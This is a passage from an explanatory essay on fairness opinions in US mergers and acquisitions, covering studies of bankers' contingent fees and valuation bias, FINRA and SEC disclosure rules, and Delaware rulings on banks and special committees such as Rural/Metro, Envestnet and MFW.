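But the chance could well be below 2.6%. After a takeover, the acquired company's shares stop trading, so nobody observes what they would have been worth. If the buyer later does very well, the bank can credit the buyer's skill. Because the range of fair prices is wide, a critic has to show that the price was outside any reasonable range, which is much harder than showing that it was low. Cleveland concludes that reputation is at most a weak check, because people outside the bank learn too little about the quality of fairness opinions, and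 that bankers would favour their clients even for modest fees.

Shareholders and judges may respect a bank that often refuses to call a deal fair, but boards and managers choose the bank, and those who fear a refusal can hire another. The reputation that wins a bank business might therefore be one for getting deals done.

### Deals with an opinion and deals without one

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, compared mergers from 1994 to 2003 that had a fairness opinion with those that did not. When the company being sold had an opinion, it made no difference to deal outcomes. When the acquirer had one, it paid a lower premium, and a still lower one if several advisers had given opinions. Yet the acquirer's shares did 2.3% worse around the announcement than those of acquirers without an opinion, especially if the premium was high. Kisgen and colleagues infer that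 investors were sceptical of these deals.

Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found a similar discount among shareholders of both buyers and sellers, who marked down deals in which the advising banks had supplied opinions. The discount was smaller when the bank had a good reputation, which suggests that investors give some weight to it. Contingent fees appeared to have no effect on the discount. The paper also found signs that boards sought opinions as legal cover against unhappy shareholders, and concluded that banks and boards might both be serving their own interests.

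A more innocent explanation for the discounts is that boards choose whether to get an opinion, and they have more reason to get one when they expect the deal to be unpopular. Suppose that of 100 acquisitions, 50 are clearly sensible and 50 are doubtful. The acquirer's shares rise 1% when investors learn of a sensible deal and fall 3% when they learn of a doubtful one. Boards get opinions for 10 of the sensible deals and 30 of the doubtful ones. The average share price reaction is then –2.0% for deals with an opinion and –0.3% for deals without, even though the opinions have no effect in this example.

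Liu (2015), a dissertation on deals from 1996 to 2011, tried to correct for boards' choice of whether to buy an opinion. With the correction, opinions did not harm shareholders on either side of the deal and seemed to benefit both. Such corrections are fragile because they usually require a factor that affects whether a board buys an opinion but not how good the deal is, and few such factors exist. Still, the change in the result shows how much the earlier comparisons depended on which boards had bought opinions. Four in five companies being sold had an opinion, so the comparison group for them was also small and probably unusual.

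### Comparing contingent fees with fixed ones

If contingent fees lead banks to approve poor offers, companies that paid fixed fees should have sold for more. Calomiris and Hitscherich tested this on their 170 deals, all completed takeovers worth over $100 million and announced from 1994 to 2002. They measured the premium against the share price four weeks before the announcement.

| Seller's bank | Deals | Average premium |
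|---|---|---|
| No fixed fee | 65 | 58.9% |
| Largest fixed share of the fee | 53 | 50.5% |
| Had earlier ties to the buyer | 30 | 53.4% |
| Had no such ties | 140 | 54.9% |

The premium was higher where the whole fee was contingent, the opposite of what the critics would expect. Part of that gap arises because a high price increases the contingent part of a fee, which makes the fixed part a smaller share of the total. Recalculating the shares using an expected price raised the average premium for deals with largely fixed fees to 55.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and regressions that controlled for risk and debt also showed no effect of fixed fees or earlier ties.

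They concluded that the evidence mostly favours the banks. That evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because premiums in the sample ran from –16% to 336%, and that much noise could easily hide a real effect. Based on their published standard errors, the 95% range for the corrected gap runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of fixed fees to about 20 in favour of contingent fees. For a share trading at $10, the data are therefore compatible with contingent fees causing the holder a loss of as much as $1.30. The same calculation for earlier ties to the buyer gives a possible loss of about $1.40.

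To keep the deals comparable, Calomiris and Hitscherich also left out management buyouts, leveraged buyouts and deals in which insiders take a company private. Bias may be more likely in those deals, because the people who influence the choice of bank may want a low price. In the ordinary takeovers they studied, premiums were higher when the buyer signed executives to employment contracts (61.1% against 48.8%), though the difference was no longer clearly significant after adjusting for other features of the deals. Premiums should have been lower in those cases if executives were trading a lower price for jobs with the buyer.

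Cain and Denis (2010) studied the valuations in fairness opinions for mergers negotiated between 1998 and 2005 in *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* The leading banks were more accurate than the others, but accuracy was unrelated to whether the fee was contingent. Acquirers' banks were more optimistic about the target's value than targets' banks were. Cain's dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, reports that acquirers' banks on average valued targets well above the offer price, whatever their fees, rank or ties to either side. An acquirer's board wants to hear that it is getting a bargain, so this looks like a bias towards the client, but the form of the fee does not explain it.

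According to the dissertation, the sellers' banks valued the targets correctly on average. This is less reassuring if "correctly" means close to the offer price, the benchmark used to judge acquirers' banks optimistic. By that measure, a bank that worked backwards from a $13 offer to a $13 valuation would be rated perfectly accurate.

Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Equity*, make a neater comparison using 29 deals in which one of the seller's banks had a contingent fee and another did not. Both banks valued the same company at the same time, so differences between companies cannot distort the result. The banks with contingent fees used an average discount rate of 13.19%, and the others 13.31%. A bank that wanted to make the offer look generous would have used a higher rate. In the full sample, where 83% of opinions came from banks with contingent fees, those banks also used,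 if anything, slightly lower rates.

Four studies found no sign that contingent fees distort opinions, and together they make it hard to argue that the fee alone drives banks to falsify their numbers. But the fee could still do harm in two ways these tests would miss. A bank whose range runs from $11 to $20 can call $13 fair without changing any of its assumptions. The harm can also occur during the bargaining, before anyone writes an opinion, as in the example above, where the deal settled at $13 when $14 was available. In each of the 29 pairs, both banks also had the same client and probably the same forecasts, so their numbers would agree just as closely if managers had influenced both.

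### Takeovers that fell through

Whether a valuation contains any truth is a separate question from whether it is biased. Truth was long hard to study because a company's shares stop trading when its sale closes. In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, Shaffer studied deals that collapsed unexpectedly, usually after scrutiny by regulators, when shareholders had already received the bank's valuation. The company's shares kept trading, so their later price could be used to check the valuation.

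Shaffer found that, among companies whose deals collapsed, those that banks had valued more highly relative to the share price and the offer tended to do better over the medium to long term. For example, if two companies traded at $10 before receiving offers of $13, one valued at $15 would tend to do better than one valued at $12. Investors already knew the share prices and the offers, so the valuations must have contained something the market had missed. The bankers may have seen confidential plans, or they may have carefully analyzed companies that the market had mispriced. Regulators ended most of these deals, which strengthens this interpretation. If shareholders had ended them by rejecting the price, the collapse itself might have reflected a belief that the company was worth more.

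There were only a few such deals, so Shaffer also used completed ones, estimating what the target had been worth to the acquirer from the acquirer's later performance. The valuations also helped predict this worth, even after accounting for the target's share price before the deal. Shaffer's later article, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (2024), gives some of the reasons. Valuations can include the savings expected from the merger and separate a company's own value from a rise in its shares caused by takeover rumours.

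Cain and Denis reached a similar conclusion from share prices. When the seller's bank had valued the target well above the offer, the acquirer's shares tended to rise around the day the proxy statement disclosed the valuation, because investors had learned that the acquirer was getting a good price. Cain analysed more than 500 valuations for a related paper, and *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012) reports that these, too, were biased but useful.

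The useful information is in the valuations, which differ from deal to deal, while the conclusion is almost always "fair." These findings therefore don't show that the letters' conclusions are informative. A shareholder who compares a $13 offer with a published range of $14 to $19 learns something, but one who reads only the bank's conclusion learns very little. Publishing that range pleases the acquirer's investors but is bad news for the seller's, who learn that their own bank valued the company above the offer price.

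### Fitting the discount rate to the price

To see whether bankers exploit the discretion that Davidoff wanted to limit, Shaffer examined the discount rates they used in discounted cash flow valuations of listed targets from 2006 to 2016. Finance theory and industry custom offer a benchmark for these rates. Shaffer reasoned that a bank rationalising a low price would use a higher rate than the company's risk justified, and a bank rationalising a high price would use a lower one.

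When the deal premium was five percentage points lower, the discount rate was on average 0.1 points higher than it should have been. Suppose the shares traded at $10 before the deal and the deal price drops from $13 to $12.50. An extra 0.1 points on the discount rate typically lowers the valuation by about 15 cents, which is about 30% of the 50 cents it would fall if the bank simply lowered its valuation to match the price.

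Valuations can still be informative with a 30% adjustment, since most of the difference between them comes from something other than the price. The estimate also covers only one of the assumptions a bank could adjust. Shaffer found that the practice became less common in the later years, especially among investment banks, and attributes much of the decline to a Delaware judge's criticism of Goldman Sachs's after-the-fact analysis in the *Southern Peru* case.

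### Choosing the peers

Bankers have even more freedom when they choose comparable companies. In the earlier valuation example, peers trading at 10 to 15 times earnings put the $13 offer well inside the range. With peers that trade at 8 to 12 times earnings, the range falls to $8 to $12 and the same offer looks generous.

Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions* that sellers' banks mostly chose peers that sold similar products, as they are supposed to, but beyond that leaned towards large, fast-growing companies with high valuations. This is the reverse of the simple accusation that sellers' banks pick cheap peers. Choosing such highly valued companies went together with higher premiums. The most natural reading is that banks use expensive peers as a bargaining tool to persuade the buyer to pay more. This can work even if buyers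 don't believe the comparison, as long as it gives the seller's side an argument.

In Duke University's *Summary of "The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations"* (2021), Claudia Imperatore and three co-authors report the opposite tendency when boards feared lawsuits. Shareholders who reject a merger price can ask a judge to set the value of their shares, a procedure called appraisal. In 2007 a Delaware ruling strengthened this right, and hedge funds began buying shares in companies with pending mergers to sue. From 2013 to 2016, nearly one in three Delaware mergers faced such a suit.

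The ruling was a good natural experiment because it changed the risk for companies incorporated in Delaware and left it largely unchanged for others. The researchers studied 663 opinions that sellers obtained for mergers completed from 2000 to 2015. For each opinion, they compared the typical value-to-sales ratio of the chosen peers with the ratios of all the peer groups the bank could have chosen. After the ruling, the value of the peers in Delaware deals fell by 32.8% relative to deals elsewhere. The shift appeared in large deals, where a lawsuit would be worth bringing, but not in small ones. It was also stronger when the target's chief executive was staying with the merged company and owned few of the target's shares. Such an executive would suffer from an expensive lawsuit after the merger but gain little from a higher price.

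Using low-valued peers seems to have helped deter appraisal suits. The likelihood of a suit rose by 6.4% for Delaware companies with low-valued peers and by 20.3% for those with high-valued ones. Premiums also rose in Delaware after the ruling, as one would expect if buyers were paying more to avoid suits, but they rose less where the peers were low-valued. Imperatore and colleagues conclude that using such peers can spare the merged company a lawsuit while leaving the target's shareholders with a lower price.

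The two studies of peers are compatible because one describes which companies banks usually choose, and the other describes how the choice changed when a particular risk increased. For example, Delaware banks might have switched from very expensive peers to moderately expensive ones. A bank's purpose can also change during a deal. During the bargaining, a high valuation helps it get a better price for the client. Once the parties have agreed on $13, a valuation of $16 only helps people who want to sue.

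This also complicates the idea that lawsuits make bankers more honest. The discount rates Shaffer studied improved after a judge criticised a bank's valuation, and bankers could protect themselves from such criticism by doing better work. But their choice of peers got worse after a ruling made the price easier to attack, since they could protect themselves by making the price look better.

### When managers are the buyers

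The largest measured distortion comes from management buyouts, which Calomiris and Hitscherich excluded. Eaton and colleagues drew 1,000 deals at random from 4,337 takeovers between 1993 and 2017, read the filings, and found usable discount rates in 899. They studied the cost of equity, which is the yearly return shareholders require and the rate used to discount cash that belongs to them. When a bank published only a blended rate for shareholders and lenders, the researchers calculated the shareholders' part from the company's accounts.

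Banks used an average discount rate of 15.25%. The capital asset pricing model, which Goldman used for Electronic Arts, gave an average of 11.78% for the same companies. Bankers thus tend to value companies lower than they would with the textbook model, though they may have good reasons, such as the extra risk of small companies.

The rates were 4.1 to 5.6 points higher in management buyouts than in other deals, depending on which other factors the calculation included. Size, volatility and how strongly the shares moved with the market did not explain the gap. Private-equity money did not explain it either, because buyouts in which managers took no part had rates within a point of those in ordinary takeovers. Management buyouts differed in that the managers, who supply the forecasts and have a say in hiring the bank, were on the buying side.

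Four points make an enormous difference to a valuation. Adding them to the example company's 10% discount rate, with growth still at 3%, changes the result like this:

$$\frac{100}{0.10-0.03} = 1{,}429 \text{ million} \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{100}{0.14-0.03} = 909 \text{ million}$$

At 14%, the company is worth $9.09 a share instead of $14.29, or 36% less. A $13 offer goes from 9% below the estimated value to 43% above it, though neither the business nor the managers' forecasts have changed. The effect is as large as it can be at these rates because the example company has no debt. If lenders supplied half its capital, raising the cost of equity by four points would raise the blended rate by only about two. The value would then fall to about $11.11, and the $13 offer would still go from looking poor to looking generous.

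These results call for some caution because only about 2% of the sample, or around 20 deals, were management buyouts. The 95% range for the lowest estimate runs from about 0.3 to 8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Another possible explanation is that managers buy companies with risks that ordinary measures miss. But other researchers have found managers making their companies look worse before a buyout. Eaton and colleagues cite one study in which managers shifted accounting items to reduce reported earnings and another in which they timed the release of bad news, though a third study found no manipulation of earnings.

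The five banks that advised on the most deals used discount rates 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points lower than other banks did. In the example, lowering the rate by one point raises the value from $14.29 to $16.67. The leading banks may use lower rates because they have a reputation to protect and so work harder for their clients' shareholders, or because they prefer safer clients, whose discount rates ought to be lower. Eaton and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two explanations.

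They also could not show that high discount rates led to low prices. Across all the deals, the rate a bank used had no significant link to the premium shareholders received. Premiums tended to be lower when the bank used a high rate and stated it as a single figure instead of a range, but this pattern was no longer significant once they compared companies within the same industry. With about 20 management buyouts, it would be hard to tell whether the valuation led shareholders to sell for less or the bank merely justified a price the managers would have got anyway.

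## Disclosure rules and lawsuits as checks on bankers

US regulators let a bank take a contingent fee, work for the buyer on other deals and still write the fairness opinion. They mostly just require disclosure of these conflicts. Shareholders who think the disclosure was false, or that the bank damaged the sale, can sue.

### What banks and companies must reveal

The bank must follow disclosure rules set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that US brokers and investment banks fund and must join. Its client must follow those set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

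| | FINRA Rule 5150 | SEC proxy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The bank, in its opinion letter | The company, in its proxy statement |
| When | On issuing the opinion, usually the day the board votes | Before the shareholders vote |
| Contingent pay | Whether there is any | Whether there is any, and how much |
| Other paid work for either side | Material relationships in the past two years, or expected ones | The same, with the amounts |
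| Which deals | Any opinion that public shareholders are likely to see or read about | Mergers that need a vote, but not ordinary cash tender offers |

Under FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, the bank must also disclose whether it independently checked the client's information and whether an internal committee approved the opinion. A committee review must include people from outside the deal team, but the bank decides which deals get one. Mercer Capital's *FINRA Rule 2290 Aims to Increase Transparency of Fairness Opinions*, which uses the rule's original number, objects that the bank need not disclose the size of its contingent fee, even though a $1 million fee is more worrying than a $50,000 one.

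The rule was proposed in 2004, and the SEC (2007) approved it after four amendments. Berger and colleagues found that 19 organisations had lobbied FINRA about it. All the FINRA members among them opposed the rule, while investor groups supported it and asked for more.

Rule 5150 is of limited help to a board because disclosure comes late. Directors choose a bank at the start of a sale, but the rule requires the bank to disclose conflicts only when it issues the opinion, often months later, so a careful board asks about them much earlier.

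### One regulator or two

Berger and colleagues tested whether these rules improved disclosure. Before December 2007, the SEC required companies to disclose a bank's conflicts in mergers but not in tender offers, and FINRA had no such requirement. FINRA's new rule then covered both kinds of deal, so the researchers could compare deals subject to neither regulator's rule, to either one alone, or to both.

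The researchers drew 900 deals at random from 6,139 that had a fairness opinion and were announced between 2000 and 2015. They kept 549, mainly excluding deals with missing data or no identifiable conflict. Research assistants gave each filing up to three points for detail about the bank's pay and up to three for detail about its relationships. A filing got all three points for pay if it gave the amount, the structure of the fee, and enough information to separate the charge for advice from the charge for the opinion.

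| Comparison | Change in score, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| SEC alone against no regulator | +0.9 |
| FINRA alone against no regulator | +2.9 |
| Both against SEC alone | +1.8 |
| Both against FINRA alone | –0.3 |

The paper also reports the first two effects as 6% and 12% of a standard deviation, which makes them sound much smaller. Their direction is therefore safer to rely on than their size.

Surprisingly, companies disclosed slightly less under both regulators than under FINRA alone. Berger and colleagues think FINRA watches banks less closely when it expects the SEC to read the proxy statement. But the SEC deals with the company and may not notice what the bank failed to tell its client. The drop in disclosure was larger in management buyouts and other going-private deals, which the SEC probably scrutinises more, but was not statistically significant in months when SEC staff had unusually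 many filings to review.

This is plausible, but nobody outside FINRA can check it because FINRA does not publish which banks it examines or what it finds. The drop is also small, and with the fullest set of controls it narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. Tender offers made up only about a fifth of the sample and may differ from mergers in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The evidence for FINRA's rule itself is better, since disclosure improved after 2007 in both kinds of deal.

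The researchers measured how much detail companies gave about the conflicts they admitted, and assumed that these disclosures were truthful. A company could therefore get a high score of six points even if its bank described one conflict fully and hid another.

When the energy company El Paso sold itself, Goldman Sachs did not reveal that its lead banker owned about $340,000 of the buyer's shares. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch reviewed FINRA's enforcement actions from January 2008 to June 2013, a period that includes the El Paso case, and found no public censure of an investment banker for merger work.

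### The sale of Rural/Metro

Lawsuits can expose a hidden conflict because plaintiffs may get to read the bankers' emails. The best-known example is the lawsuit over the 2011 sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, to the investment firm Warburg Pincus for $17.25 a share.

Rural/Metro's directors had hired RBC Capital Markets to advise them. A larger competitor, Emergency Medical Services, was for sale at the same time, and RBC hoped to lend money to whoever bought it. RBC's bankers thought investment firms would be more likely to borrow from RBC if it was also handling the sale of Rural/Metro. They did not tell the directors about this plan. Running the two sales at the same time suited RBC, but some potential bidders for Rural/Metro stayed away because they were busy with the competitor.

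After Warburg bid, RBC's bankers lobbied it for a role in financing the Rural/Metro purchase too. The directors knew that RBC might offer a loan to buyers, but not that their bankers were asking Warburg for work when they should have been pressing it to pay more.

As the signing approached, the bankers lowered their valuation, which made the $17.25 price look better. Part of the analysis used an earnings figure that the proxy statement wrongly attributed to a consensus of Wall Street analysts. The directors first received a valuation late in the evening, shortly before they met and approved the sale. RBC never got the lending work, because Warburg used other banks.

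The trial judge, Travis Laster, calculated that the shares were worth $21.42, so shareholders had lost $4.17 per share. He held RBC responsible for 83% of the loss, or about $76 million before interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015). The directors and a second bank had settled before the trial for far less. The SEC separately fined RBC $2.5 million, about a thirtieth of the damages, over the proxy statement.

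The ruling mattered to other banks because RBC had to pay for the directors' failure of care, and the charter clauses that excuse directors from such payments don't protect their bankers. A bank can be liable if it knows a board is breaching its duty of care and takes part by misleading the directors or creating what the court called an "informational vacuum."

### What a bank has to know

This kind of claim is called aiding and abetting a breach of duty, and shareholders must prove that the bank knowingly participated in the breach. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court made this harder to prove in a case about the sale of Mindbody, a software company. Mindbody's chief executive wanted a quick sale and expected to work for the buyer afterwards, and he favoured the buyer in the sale process. The buyer then failed to correct a misleading proxy statement, though its contract required it to point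 out omissions.

McGuireWoods' *Delaware Court’s EngageSmart Decision Clarifies Sell-Side Financial Advisers Still Face Heightened Aiding* (2026) explains that the buyer escaped liability because it had not actively helped and the chief executive already knew everything the buyer knew. To be liable, a defendant must actually know that someone is breaching a duty, know that its own conduct is legally improper, and substantially assist the breach. It is not enough that the defendant should have known of the breach, or that it knew and did nothing.

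This test makes sense for a buyer, whose job is to get a good deal for itself. A seller's bank has a different job, and in three rulings between February and May 2026 Laster suggested that the stricter test should not apply to it. He reasoned that the company hires the bank to help directors do their duty. Because directors rely heavily on the bank, it is also more likely than an outsider to have contributed to any breach. But the Supreme Court had warned in the RBC case against holding banks liable whenever they fail to prevent a board's mistakes. McGuireWoods also objects that a bank can hardly correct a proxy statement it does not write or control.

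Laster's February ruling concerned EngageSmart, a payments company whose controlling shareholder, General Atlantic, needed cash. Shareholders claimed that the company's bank, a longtime adviser to General Atlantic, had deliberately limited its search for buyers, shut out the special committee's own bank and tipped off the eventual buyer about price. They also claimed that the bank had worked for the buyer, though the proxy statement disclosed only that it "may" have. Laster let the claim against the bank go ahead and dismissed the one against the buyer.

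Early in 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick also refused to dismiss a claim against a bank, in a case about the electric-vehicle maker Electric Last Mile. The bank had allegedly allowed board presentations to include projections that conflicted with earlier ones it had received. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Chancery Dismisses Claims Financial Advisor Steered Deal to a Favored Bidder*, point out that the conflicting information came from a different transaction. McCormick treated the bank as knowing that information, without considering whether another team had handled the transaction behind an internal information barrier.

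In both cases the judge had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' factual allegations were true, so neither ruling means that the bank did what the shareholders claimed.

### Two higher bids for Envestnet

A suit over the sale of Envestnet, which made software for financial advisers, ended differently in July 2026. The investment firm Bain Capital had made an offer in March 2024, and the board hired Morgan Stanley. The bank would earn about $50 million, all but $3 million of it only if the company was sold. Two other bidders then appeared, the investment firm GTCR and FNZ, a company in the same business as Envestnet.

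| Offer per share | Bain | GTCR | FNZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2024 | $62–64 | $70–75 | $67–71 |
| May | $67.50 | $72.50 | $71 |
| June | $62.75, then $63.15 | Withdrew | $70, without secured financing |

GTCR complained of limited access to data and managers when it withdrew. Morgan Stanley told the board that GTCR had received much the same access as the other bidders and had cancelled several hours of meetings. GTCR later told Envestnet's interim chief executive that it had got ahead of itself. FNZ asked for three or four more weeks to find the money, and its offer depended on the sale of a struggling data business. The directors accepted Bain's offer of $63.15 a share on June 25. That was 11.7% above the share price before takeover reports affected it, but near the bottom of Morgan Stanley's latest valuation range of $60.75 to $76.50.

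Morgan Stanley had earned $30 million to $50 million from Bain and related companies in the previous two years. It expected its current work for them to bring in "significantly more" than its fee from Envestnet. Shareholders learned both facts from the proxy statement. They sued the directors for favouring Bain, and sued the bank for helping the directors do so.

In *Berger v. Fox*, the judge (David, 2026) dismissed the whole case, mainly because of the shareholders' vote. (Paul Berger, the plaintiff, is not the Berger who studied disclosure.) Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule when a deal involves no controlling shareholder and a fully informed, uncoerced majority of disinterested shareholders approves it. Holders of 75.3% of the shares not owned by directors and officers had voted yes, so the case depended on whether the company had told them enough.

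David held that it had. Shareholders knew the rough scale of the bank's work for Bain, and an exact forecast of future fees would have been guesswork. The company had not told them that, before Envestnet hired Morgan Stanley for the sale, the bank had given Bain an analysis of a possible buyout at $60 to $80 a share. David thought this omission unimportant because Bain had studied Envestnet for years and the range was wide enough to include every bid.

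David would have dismissed the case even without the vote. Nobody disputed the directors' independence, and a charter clause protected them from claims of carelessness, so the plaintiffs had to show bad faith. But the board had met more than a dozen times and pushed Bain to pay more. It had also sent its law firm, not the bank, to find out what was bothering GTCR. Morgan Stanley had disclosed its ties to the board five times, and the plaintiffs had no facts suggesting that it hid information or acted without the board's approval. She added that the bank had little reason to favour Bain, because it had similar relationships with the other bidders and its contingent fee rewarded a higher price.

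Those last two points are the weakest. In May the bank reported fees of $40 million to $50 million from both Bain and GTCR, but its June update put GTCR's at $15 million to $30 million and Bain's at $30 million to $50 million. As for the contingent fee, suppose that rejecting Bain would have left only FNZ's $70 offer, which had a chance $p$ of closing, and that the shares would otherwise have gone back to $56.54. At $70, the bank's fee would have been at most about $55 million. Waiting for FNZ would then have paid, on average, if:

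$$\text{Shareholders (per share):}\quad 70p + 56.54(1-p) > 63.15, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 49\%$$

$$\text{Bank (fee in millions):}\quad 55p + 3(1-p) > 50, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 90\%$$

So the fee rewarded a higher price, but it rewarded certainty of a sale much more. That doesn't show Morgan Stanley steered the board. FNZ still hadn't secured its financing after two months, and directors who put its chances below 50% were right to take Bain's offer.

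Weinstein and colleagues note that David applied the Mindbody test without discussing whether it should cover a seller's bank. The answer might not have changed the result, because David found only speculation that Morgan Stanley had misbehaved in its talks with bidders. The EngageSmart plaintiffs, by contrast, described a tip about price and a committee's bank that was shut out of the sale. Until the Delaware Supreme Court settles the question, a bank's exposure may depend partly on which judge gets the case.

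Companies now have a clearer idea of how much to disclose. In *M&A Advisor Disclosures After Brookfield, Inovalon and Berger* (2026), the law firm Richards Layton reads the Envestnet ruling as requiring companies to disclose the relevant relationships and their rough scale, but not exact amounts for current work.

### What readers can do with a disclosed conflict

Some shareholders sue before the vote, when a judge can still order more disclosure. Law360's *Fox Investor Sues Over Morgan Stanley Role In $22B Deal* reports a 2026 suit over Fox's planned purchase of the streaming company Roku. A Fox shareholder asked the Court of Chancery to block a vote tied to the deal until investors learned more about Morgan Stanley's alleged conflicts. Even if such a plaintiff wins, shareholders still have to work out what the extra information means for the price.

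Shareholders will find it hard to correct a favourable opinion for bias. If they learn that a bank would have approved any deal, they can only ignore its approval. Disclosure then keeps them from trusting a worthless letter, but they still don't know whether their deal is bad.

A valuation is easier to correct, provided the reader knows how large the bias is. The middle of Morgan Stanley's June range was about $68.63. If its ties to Bain had made that figure 10% too low, the right one would have been about $76, and if the ties had no effect, the figure needed no correction. A shareholder couldn't tell which was true from the phrase "significantly more," and an exact fee wouldn't have helped much, because researchers can't yet convert fees into valuation errors.

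A better estimate would still have given Envestnet's shareholders little power to improve the deal, because the other bidders were gone by the time of the vote in September 2024. A shareholder who distrusted the bank could accept $63.15 or reject it and risk the shares falling back towards $56.54, so voting yes was reasonable even for someone who suspected that the board could have got $70. Disclosure gave the directors and the bank a strong defence, because the shareholders' votes became the main ground for dismissing the suit.

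Directors can do more about a banker's conflict if they learn of it early. They can hire another bank, change the fee or keep the banker out of talks with a favoured bidder. In the EngageSmart case, Laster stressed that disclosing a conflict does not remove its effect, so the board still has to take one of these steps. Morgan Stanley gave Envestnet's board its first list of ties on April 2, before the board formally engaged it for the sale. The warning that Bain would pay it "significantly more" came on July 10, two weeks after the directors had accepted Bain's price and one day before they approved the merger agreement.

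## How a special committee works and what its approval does in law

When a company deals with its own controlling shareholder, many of its directors may not be free to act on a conflict they learn of, so the board can hand the deal to a special committee. Delaware law doesn't require this, though the Delaware Supreme Court called committees a best practice in *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024). Controlling shareholders agree to committees largely because a proper committee's approval makes a deal much harder to attack in court.

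### The committee that faced Ronald Perelman

In 2011 the investor Ronald Perelman wanted to buy the shares of M&F Worldwide, a holding company, that his firm MacAndrews & Forbes didn't own. The firm held 43.4% of the company. Chancellor Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, described the special committee's work in *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation*.

Perelman's firm offered $24 a share on June 13. It promised from the outset, in its offer letter, that it would not go ahead without the approval of an independent committee and of the holders of a majority of the shares it did not own. The board met the next day. Two directors who worked for Perelman left the room, as did the head of a subsidiary, who had already supported the offer. The independent directors then set up a committee.

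Timing matters because a committee formed after the price is settled can only react to it, as Trans Union's board did. A controlling shareholder who has not yet promised a vote can also offer that vote in exchange for a lower price.

The committee started with five members, but Bruce Slovin stepped down after a day. He met the New York Stock Exchange's independence rules but had "some current relationships that could raise questions". Shareholders later challenged three of the four who remained. Martha Byorum had been to Perelman's house, and one of his closest aides had invited her onto the board. An affiliate of the investment bank she worked for had received $100,000 from a company in which Perelman's firm owned a large stake.

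Strine found her independent. Under Delaware law, the plaintiffs had to show that such ties mattered to her in particular, and they had offered no evidence about her finances. Friendship can disqualify a director only if it is close. Strine's examples included people who had been each other's maids of honour or whose families had shared a beach house every summer for a decade.

The board's resolution let the committee investigate the offer, negotiate any part of it and turn it down. Strine contrasted this with weaker mandates that only let a committee "evaluate" an offer. Such a committee can conclude that $24 is too low but has no authority to ask for $26.

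The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* bars a committee from adopting a merger agreement or recommending it to shareholders, so even a strong committee needs the full board to act. M&F Worldwide's board resolved not to approve the deal unless the committee recommended it, because otherwise the board could have overruled the committee.

The committee hired its own law firm, Willkie Farr, and its own bank, Evercore. Perelman's bank, Moelis, had valued the shares at $10 to $32. With only the buyer's valuation to rely on, the committee would have had little basis for rejecting any plausible offer.

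The committee's bargaining position was still poor. Perelman said he would not sell his 43%, which in practice ruled out any other buyer. Evercore looked at selling all of the company to an investment firm or selling parts of it, but the committee didn't think a sale to an investment firm would create value, and the cheque-printing business's main competitor was not going to offer enough to lift the share price. The committee met eight times over three months and got Perelman to raise his offer by $1, to $25.

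The $25 price was 47% above the last price before the offer, $16.96. But the shares had traded at $20 to $24 in May, when Perelman began to consider a buyout, and $25 is only 4% above the top of that range. A judge would ask whether Perelman had picked a low moment to bid when reviewing the deal for entire fairness, but not under the business judgment rule.

### Why a refusal has to be final

If a special committee refuses a deal, the controlling shareholder may be able to make a tender offer to the other shareholders, who may accept a poor price because they fear being left with shares that hardly anyone trades. The controlling shareholder can gain from threatening this offer without making it.

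In the earlier valuation example, a share was worth $14.29 if the company stayed independent and $18.57 to the buyer. If the two sides bargain equally well, they split the difference between the buyer's value and what the sellers can expect if talks fail. Now suppose the buyer could succeed with a tender offer at $12:

$$\text{Final refusal:}\quad \frac{14.29+18.57}{2} = 16.43 \qquad\qquad \text{Refusal the buyer can bypass:}\quad \frac{12+18.57}{2} \approx 15.29$$

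The threat costs the shareholders more than a dollar a share, even with an honest and skilful committee. Perelman gave up this threat by promising not to proceed without the committee's approval. He also promised that a refusal would not harm his future relationship with the company. Strine thought any retaliation would be hard to hide after such a public promise.

### One member with a past

In 2019, when IAC planned to separate from its subsidiary Match Group, which owned several dating services, Match had a committee with equally strong powers. The committee had three members, its own lawyers and bankers, and sole discretion to refuse. But one member, Thomas McInerney, had been IAC's finance chief. He met IAC's chief executive several times, delivered the committee's counterproposal and settled the main open terms by phone.

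The terms had improved by then. IAC had first proposed that Match pay a $2 billion dividend, most of which would go to IAC. The dividend fell to $850 million, and Match's other shareholders received an extra 2% of the new company. These changes don't show whether another negotiator would have got more.

The trial judge dismissed the shareholders' suit, reasoning that one compromised member out of three did not disqualify a committee unless he dominated it or undermined its work. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and required every member to be independent, because a committee can't stand in for an independent negotiator if one of its members may be loyal to the other side.

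### What the minutes can prove

A judge who later reviews a committee's work needs evidence of what it did. SB 21, the 2025 law that also changed the legal effect of committee approval, lists the records shareholders may inspect before they sue. These include a committee's minutes, the materials it received and the questionnaires in which directors report their ties (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, 2025). A shareholder must have a proper purpose and ask for records specifically related to it.

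If there are no minutes, a judge may order the company to hand over other records that serve the same purpose. Shareholders can't get most emails at this stage if minutes exist. This gives committees a good reason to keep minutes, but also a reason to write them with a future judge in mind. A shareholder may get emails like those that exposed RBC's conduct in the Rural/Metro sale only after a suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

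### Thirty years of changing rewards

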